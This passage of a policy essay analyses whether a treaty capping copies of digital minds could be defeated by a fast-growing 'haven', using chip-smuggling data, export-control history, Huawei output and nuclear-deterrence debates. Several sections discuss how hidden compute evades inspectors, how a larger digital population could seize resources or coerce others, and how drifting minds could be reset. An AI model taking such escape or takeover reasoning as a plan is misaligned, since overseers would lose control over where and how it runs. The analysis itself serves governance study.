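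| Smuggling in 2025 | Inflow (m) per year | Haven's final size if it builds nothing | Final size if it replaces half its losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate, 189,000 | 0.9% | 5% | 9% |
| Central estimate, 480,000 | 2.4% | 12% | 24% |
| High estimate, 1.3 million | 6.4% | 32% | 64% |

At the central estimate, a haven that began with 1% of the world's compute would triple in size in its first year. It would eventually run most copies if the cap limited minds to less than 12% of the compute in the covered area.

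World production is growing quickly, so the leak's share of new chips may be a better guide than its absolute size. The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, which implies that smugglers took about 3.6% of the compute added that year. A haven that always received that share would end up with 3.6% of all compute. A cap that let digital minds use a tenth of covered compute would still work, because it requires control of only 91% of new chips, but a cap that let them use a hundredth would fail because it requires control of 99%.

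A small state would probably attract less smuggling than China does. It has less money and fewer companies that want the chips, and a sudden delivery of 50,000 processors would be easier to notice there. The smugglers of 2025 could also buy chips legally in most of the world and had to break the law only on the last stage of shipping. Under a treaty with nearly universal membership, every intermediary country would have its own reason to check shipments.

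Smuggling also raises the price of chips, which slows growth even when the chips get through. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Servers are about 65% of the cost of a new unit of compute, so a haven's build rate of 0.9 would fall to between 0.68 and 0.55. The haven would then double every year and a half to two years instead of every year.

### Rented machines and changing rules

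For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally get around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, in Malaysia for example. A cap that required permits for rented machines would have this gap only if the machines were in a country outside the treaty.

American policy on both sales and rentals changed several times in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, relaxed its rules in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters could apply case by case to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, provided that shipments of a product to China did not exceed half of its shipments to American users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips.

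In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need licences wherever they operate. It tightened the rules in November, and exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will rent significant compute to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, enough for roughly 1,500 minds on Carlsmith's estimate of what a human brain requires. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips.

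Companies reacted within weeks. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related data centres. So controls on a concentrated industry can take effect quickly once a government decides to enforce them.

The greater danger to a cap may be that a government relaxes its chip controls. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100. If members relaxed their controls for one year and a haven with 1% of the world's compute bought a million H200s, the haven's compute would grow sixfold. That is about 2.6 of the 6.6 doublings it needs to match a frozen population under the most permissive cap, and it would still have the chips after the controls were restored.

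### How fast China replaces what it cannot buy

China's chip industry gives some idea of how quickly a determined outsider can replace an input that others withhold. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar figure for 2026, on assumptions that favour Huawei, and projects 2% for 2027. Feith cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will make 1–2% as much advanced compute as the United States.

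Even this output depends heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI calculates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies already make in quantity, and most of the rest will use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be a little over 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028. It would double about every eight months but still be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

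Whether that is slow enough depends on the kind of cap. If a treaty reserved a share of compute for minds, a rival whose output was 1% or even 4% of Nvidia's would do little to undermine it, unless the cap was very strict. The same rival would be a much bigger problem for a treaty that froze the number of minds. Suppose the limit was the number of minds that the world's AI compute could run at the end of 2025. If Huawei kept producing chips at its 2026 rate indefinitely, it would sustain 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of that compute. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which would sustain three to four and a half times the frozen total.

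China is far better placed than any small haven, because it already had a large foundry, memory makers, and many engineers when the controls began. Even so, Epoch AI expects China's lithography to remain behind until after 2030, keeping its transistors about half as dense as TSMC's best, and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years for the rest of the decade. A city-state that started with none of this would presumably take much longer to catch up.

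A haven might not need to start from nothing if China were willing to sell it chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Huawei's chip is about 29% as good per dollar, which is above the 22% that a substitute must reach to sustain a haven that would otherwise double yearly. The figure for a whole data centre would be lower, because a weak chip needs a server and a building just as a strong one does, and Huawei's software is less mature. But if memory speed matters more to digital minds than arithmetic speed, the two chips are about equally good value.

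At present China has no chips to spare. Once it does, a treaty without China would leave the haven with a supplier.

### Finding machines that nobody declared

Published proposals for AI treaties express fair confidence that large sites could be found. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Their owners could spread them over 300 sites of 1,000 chips, each using too little power to stand out.

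Experience with chip smuggling suggests lower confidence. The central estimate of the smuggled stock is about twice that 1.5%, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that only a quarter of diverted compute is detected. Investigators can be reasonably quick when they do succeed. Some of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors had published their charges by the following April. That is within the 17 months inspectors would have for finding hidden sites that doubled yearly, but the limit also applies to the cases that nobody finds. The comparison is imperfect because the smugglers were evading American officials. Selling the chips is legal in China, so their new owners had no need to hide them from the Chinese government.

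Finding every AI chip might not be enough either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that society must be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds. Their reasons are mainly moral, since an owner could create, imprison or mistreat a mind inside a single machine without anyone outside knowing. If they are right, a cap would also have to cover hardware that the statistics on AI chips leave out, such as gaming computers and old servers.

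Monitoring on that scale would normally destroy privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the computer it inspects. It would report whether it had found a crime and then discard all its other memories of the visit. If its source code were public, owners and governments could check how it worked. This might solve the problem of inspecting declared machines, but someone would still have to find the undeclared ones. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

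### When chip control fails

Chip control fails if the haven can make good enough chips for itself, even if they aren't the most advanced. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and its manufacturer prints it without extreme ultraviolet machines. Members would therefore have to control older lithography machines as well as ASML's best, and also the spare parts and engineers that keep them running.

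Better software raises the number of minds per machine at the yearly rate e, which weakens the controls even if the haven never makes a chip. Against a frozen population, the fraction of inputs that members must deny rises from 1 − d/a to 1 − (d − e)/a. The next table again uses a wear-out rate of 0.2.

| Yearly gain in minds per machine | Inputs to deny if hardware would double yearly | Inputs to deny if hardware would double monthly |
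|---|---|---|
| none | 78% | 97.7% |
| 5% | 83% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 88% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 98% | 99.8% |
| more than 22% | impossible | impossible |

There seems to be no published estimate of e for digital minds. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents per unit of compute grew nearly 1.8-fold a year. His index compares hardware, so this figure is not a good substitute for e. The gain came from chips with better memory and faster links, which a haven without access to new chips would not have. The earlier calculation that such a haven could match a frozen population in about 12 years therefore holds only if software alone produces the same yearly gain.

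Better software could also make weak chips adequate. Epoch AI points out that new algorithms might reduce the need for fast memory (HBM), the part China finds hardest to make. Members who relied on controlling HBM could then lose most of their coverage even if no chips crossed a border.

Hardware that the haven stockpiles before the cap begins is a more limited threat. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Similarly, a haven that bought a spare for each of its machines could keep its population steady for about five years without buying more, if the spares did not deteriorate in storage, but it could not multiply its population 99-fold.

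But a stockpile can last until something better replaces it. Huawei's imported memory kept its production going while Chinese memory makers prepared to expand, and a haven could use its five years to build a factory or find a new supplier. A haven could also run all its machines at once and spend the extra income on expansion. Negotiating a treaty could easily take longer than the four to six months needed to make a chip and put it to work, so members would need to restrict sales before they announced the terms.

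## What a leak defeats and what it leaves standing

A cap can have several purposes, so a haven that outnumbers the covered area does not necessarily defeat it. Bostrom and Shulman want to regulate the reproduction of digital minds to protect one-person-one-vote elections, keep a basic income affordable, and prevent the creation of minds with bad lives. Governments might also want a cap to protect wages, influence which values prevail, or limit the total number of digital minds. Some of these aims can be met however much copying happens abroad, but others fail long before the haven has a majority. The arithmetic below is original, except for figures credited to a source.

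### Votes and public money

Copies in the haven can't vote in a member state's elections, even if there are a billion of them. A cap can therefore protect one-person-one-vote at home however large the haven becomes, as long as the haven's copies stay off the electoral roll. They might get onto it by moving to a member state and becoming citizens, while hidden copies already there might register under false identities. A few could be enough to change a result, because copies of one mind would probably vote alike. If a candidate is winning by 51% to 49%, extra voters equal to 2% of the electorate could produce a tie by all backing the other candidate. Members would also have to avoid international bodies that allot votes by population, since a haven that doubled yearly would have 56% of all running copies after seven years.

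Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication. This would make such copying less attractive and reduce the damage it does. They hold that two minds that differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status, but that there can be practical reasons for the law to treat them differently.

Their suggestion would help against hidden voters, but it does not address copies made legally in a haven. A copy without a vote can still undercut a human lawyer, and it can suffer. Officials would need some way to tell an illegal copy from the permitted original, which shares all its memories up to the moment of copying. The penalty would also fall on minds that may have had no say in their creation. A large class of voteless copies would also go against Hanson's recommendation to let uploads live, work and trade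 through the same institutions as everyone else. He observes that sharply segregated classes have often rebelled.

Basic income is also mainly a domestic matter. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a guaranteed income for uploads would quickly go bankrupt if they could copy themselves without limit, even if the economy grew extremely fast. If the number of claimants doubled every year while revenue grew by 18%, the affordable payment per head would fall by about 40% a year. The scheme is sustainable only if the number of claimants grows no faster than revenue. A cap at home can achieve that, provided members do not promise the same income to everyone who arrives from the haven.

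The haven could still reduce the members' revenue by attracting their machines. In the earlier example, where a quarter of tasks need minds and the cap lets minds use 10% of compute, the haven had 17% of world compute after owners moved their machines. If members raised all their revenue by taxing compute, they would have to cut the basic income by about a sixth, which would be painful, but the scheme would survive.

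### Wages, bad lives and the world total

Wages are harder to protect, because the haven's minds can sell their work abroad without leaving the haven. Suppose the haven starts with 1% of the world's mental work and that buyers spend the same total however low the price goes. If the haven doubles every year, it will grow elevenfold in about three and a half years, adding 10% to the world's supply and lowering the price by about 9%. Pay in individual professions could fall much sooner. If all the haven's initial minds entered a profession that made up 1% of mental work, they would double its workforce and halve pay per worker.

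Members could refuse to buy the haven's services, but their citizens would then pay more. Hanson would rather let wages fall and spread the gains. He argues that copying raises total wealth, so people who own a broad mix of assets, including shares in companies that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. He concedes that many people may not diversify and may later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

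Bostrom and Shulman believe that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, a miserable copy in the haven is as bad as an identical one in the covered area, and each additional copy adds the same amount of harm. Even a small leak is therefore harmful. They also don't think consent is a reliable safeguard. One unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers, and a manufacturer could design minds to approve of their own miserable existence.

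Waiting until the haven holds a majority would mean ignoring a great deal of this harm. Suppose the haven starts with one unit of population and doubles every year, while the covered area stays at 99 units. The haven takes 6.6 years to catch up, and its minds live through 141 unit-years in that time, about 18% of the world total for the period. They live through another 143 in the following year alone.

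A cap could even increase the number of bad lives. In the earlier leakage example, the cap removed 20 units of minds from the covered area and added four to the haven. If bad lives were more than five times as common in the haven as in the covered area, the cap would do more harm than good from the start. If they were equally common, the four extra units would cancel the benefit after only 2.3 years of doubling annually. Members who care most about suffering might therefore do better to bargain over how the haven treats its minds, for instance by buying its services only if it admits inspectors.

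A limit on the total number of digital minds in the world would fail soonest. If the members used the whole allowance themselves, the haven's first copy would break the limit. Suppose instead that they left room for leakage equal to a tenth of the covered population. Under the most permissive cap, a haven with 1% of world compute would use up that room in 3.3 years, half the time it needs to reach a majority. If the cap let minds use only 10% of the covered area's compute, the haven could use it up on the first day. Members could hold the total steady by shutting down one of their own copies for each one the haven added, but they would have none left after 6.6 years, and many people would regard the shutdowns as killings.

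### Displaced or merely outnumbered

If a cap is meant to influence which values prevail, the haven's share of the world's minds and resources matters directly. A government could reasonably tolerate the milder of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted, in which the population under the cap survives but makes up a shrinking fraction of the whole.

Bostrom doubts it would last. No state enforces property rights perfectly, and a much stronger population could seize what it wanted through a coup, through a series of small assaults, or by influencing governments to pass laws in its favour. The weaker side could steal too, but he expects it to lose more than it gained because it would be less productive. Its values might also change. Some of its members would probably adopt the more competitive way of life over time, and at least as many would have to come back to replace them. Finally, people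 who all want humane minds to exist in the distant future may each leave it to others to pay for them.

Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster even if humane agents survived permanently as a small minority, because the faster-growing agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. But the competitors he has in mind have lost consciousness or do nothing except work. A haven full of people who enjoyed their lives would use the same resources without wasting them. He also allows that less humane agents could be beneficial if they increased total resources enough, even while reducing the humane agents' share.

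Bostrom and Shulman compare a policy that gives humans all resources with one that gives them 0.01% and leaves the rest to digital minds that benefit far more from each unit. They suggest that ordinary humans might find the second policy at least 90% as desirable as the first, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth. This is a strong argument against treating a falling share as a failure in itself. But in their example a settlement secures the 0.01%, and a haven that simply outgrew its neighbours would not have agreed to one.

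### Living beside a larger haven

Assadi uses his three outside checks on competition to put a lower bound on the probability of what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

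He does not propose any figures, but someone who put the three probabilities at 80%, 70% and 70% would get a bound of 39%. If a haven has already outgrown a cap, neither a world government nor international coordination has restrained it. The first two probabilities are then close to 1, at least on this issue, and the bound rises to about 70%, which is the probability concerning defence.

In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi imagines countries with different rules about which digital minds people may create. If every country had a bomb that could destroy the world, even the one with the most competitive minds would have to leave the others alone. He accepts that this would not stop all competition. If whoever reached a star first could keep it, the people keenest to grab stars would end up with most of them, even if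 nobody ever fought. Strong defences could therefore protect elections and a basic income where the cap applies, but they would not stop the haven from claiming unowned resources or spreading its own values across the world.

Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to such a bomb today. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output might have significant leverage over one with 95%. He points to North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. The treaty's members could need that kind of leverage soon, because a haven that doubled yearly would go from half of all running copies to 95% in a little over four years.

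Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the case for nuclear deterrence in an exchange with Tom Davidson about Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world. He argued that a state no longer needs a large population and an advanced economy to resist coercion if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither. By his reasoning, the covered area could resist a haven a thousand times its size, which is how large the haven would be ten years after the crossover if it kept doubling yearly.

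Davidson agreed that his essay should have dealt with this, but replied that a country with such an economic lead would also gain a huge technological lead, which would probably let it eventually remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. He acknowledged that this was more speculative. Another reader added that a country with most of its industry in space would have much less to fear from a nuclear attack.

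Other analysts also disagree about whether nuclear deterrence would survive a large AI lead. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises their view: AI can do only a limited amount to give a country total dominance while its nuclear-armed rivals have secure second-strike forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make those forces less secure. A first strike that destroyed the other side's weapons could start and end a war within hours. Both views could be right at different times. Deterrence might protect the covered area for some years after the crossover, then fail as the haven's technology improved.

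Those years might be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike forces seem more likely to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Members who saw the haven pulling ahead might automate their own forces for fear of losing them. Cyberattacks would be another weakness. Bostrom and Shulman note that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware and take over production. If the victims could not tell who had attacked them, they would not know whom to retaliate against.

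The haven could also protect itself through deterrence. If it acquired nuclear weapons while it still had only 1% of the world's compute, the members could no longer safely use force to stop its growth.

### Whether a fast-growing population keeps its members

The haven's people might never become a majority if they lost interest in copying themselves. Fast-growing human groups often lose members because children do not always want families as large as their parents'.

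Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, examined the claim that high-fertility groups must eventually take over and make the world's population grow. Their model counts only women and divides them into two types. High-fertility women have F daughters on average, which is more than the one needed for replacement, and low-fertility women have fewer than one. Each daughter of a high-fertility woman keeps her mother's type with probability p. If nobody switches from low to high, the size of the high-fertility group is multiplied in each generation by

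p × F

and the group shrinks whenever this is below 1, however large its families are. In their worked example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% keep the type. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, of whom a quarter switch to high fertility. These recruits do not make up for the losses, and the model's equations imply that the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

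Arenberg and colleagues also show that large families are becoming rarer even in groups known for them. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 of their groups of Indian women. Religious Americans have higher fertility than other Americans, but the share of Americans who described themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

A group that doubles in each generation before losses has an F of 2, so it must keep more than half its offspring to gain on a static group. The table shows what happens to a group that starts with 1% of the population. The third column leaves out the people who leave. The last column counts them as joining the static group and only replacing themselves from then on, so the fast-growing group's share approaches 2p − 1.

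| Offspring who stay (p) | Growth factor per generation | Generations to match the static group | Eventual share if leavers join the static group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | never | 0% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 25 | 20% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 11 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 8 | 80% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 7 | 100% |

So a group that doubles each generation can keep 60% of its offspring and still never become a majority. To become one, it has to keep more than three quarters of them.

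Researchers disagree about how often human groups manage this. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) used a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their culture. Using American and global data, they found that groups with high fertility and high retention become a larger share of the population and make the total grow. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, describes a model in which inherited differences raise world fertility to 2.21 by 2100, compared with 1.82 without them. But it notes that no such recovery appeared during the centuries when the ancient Greek and Roman empires declined.

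Copying avoids most of the problem. In 1994 Hanson argued that copying an upload passes on values much more reliably than raising a child does, so outside ideas have less influence. A new copy wants to make copies as much as the original does, so p is close to 1 at the moment of copying. Bostrom adds that the haven could check repeatedly that a copy was identical to the original before running it.

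Bostrom points out that minds can still change later through ordinary growth, learning or new ideas. But in a haven whose population doubles yearly, more than half of the willing copies would have to turn against copying each year before their number stopped growing. That seems unlikely for minds that run at human speed. It is easier to imagine for minds that run a thousand times faster, because each would have a thousand subjective years to change its mind in each calendar year, and a chance of about 0.07% per subjective year would be enough.

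Even then, the haven would have a remedy that no human group has. Assadi notes that if an AI system's goals drift, it may be possible to reset the system to an earlier state. The owner of a machine could similarly load a saved file of a mind that was still willing to copy itself. A mind that had lost interest in copying would still count among the haven's running copies while it stayed on its machine, and it could still earn money for more hardware.

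Changes of opinion could matter more through politics. If enough of the haven's residents came to dislike low wages and crowded machines, they might vote to join the treaty. But if every copy had a vote, anyone who wanted to keep copying legal could make more voters who agreed with them.
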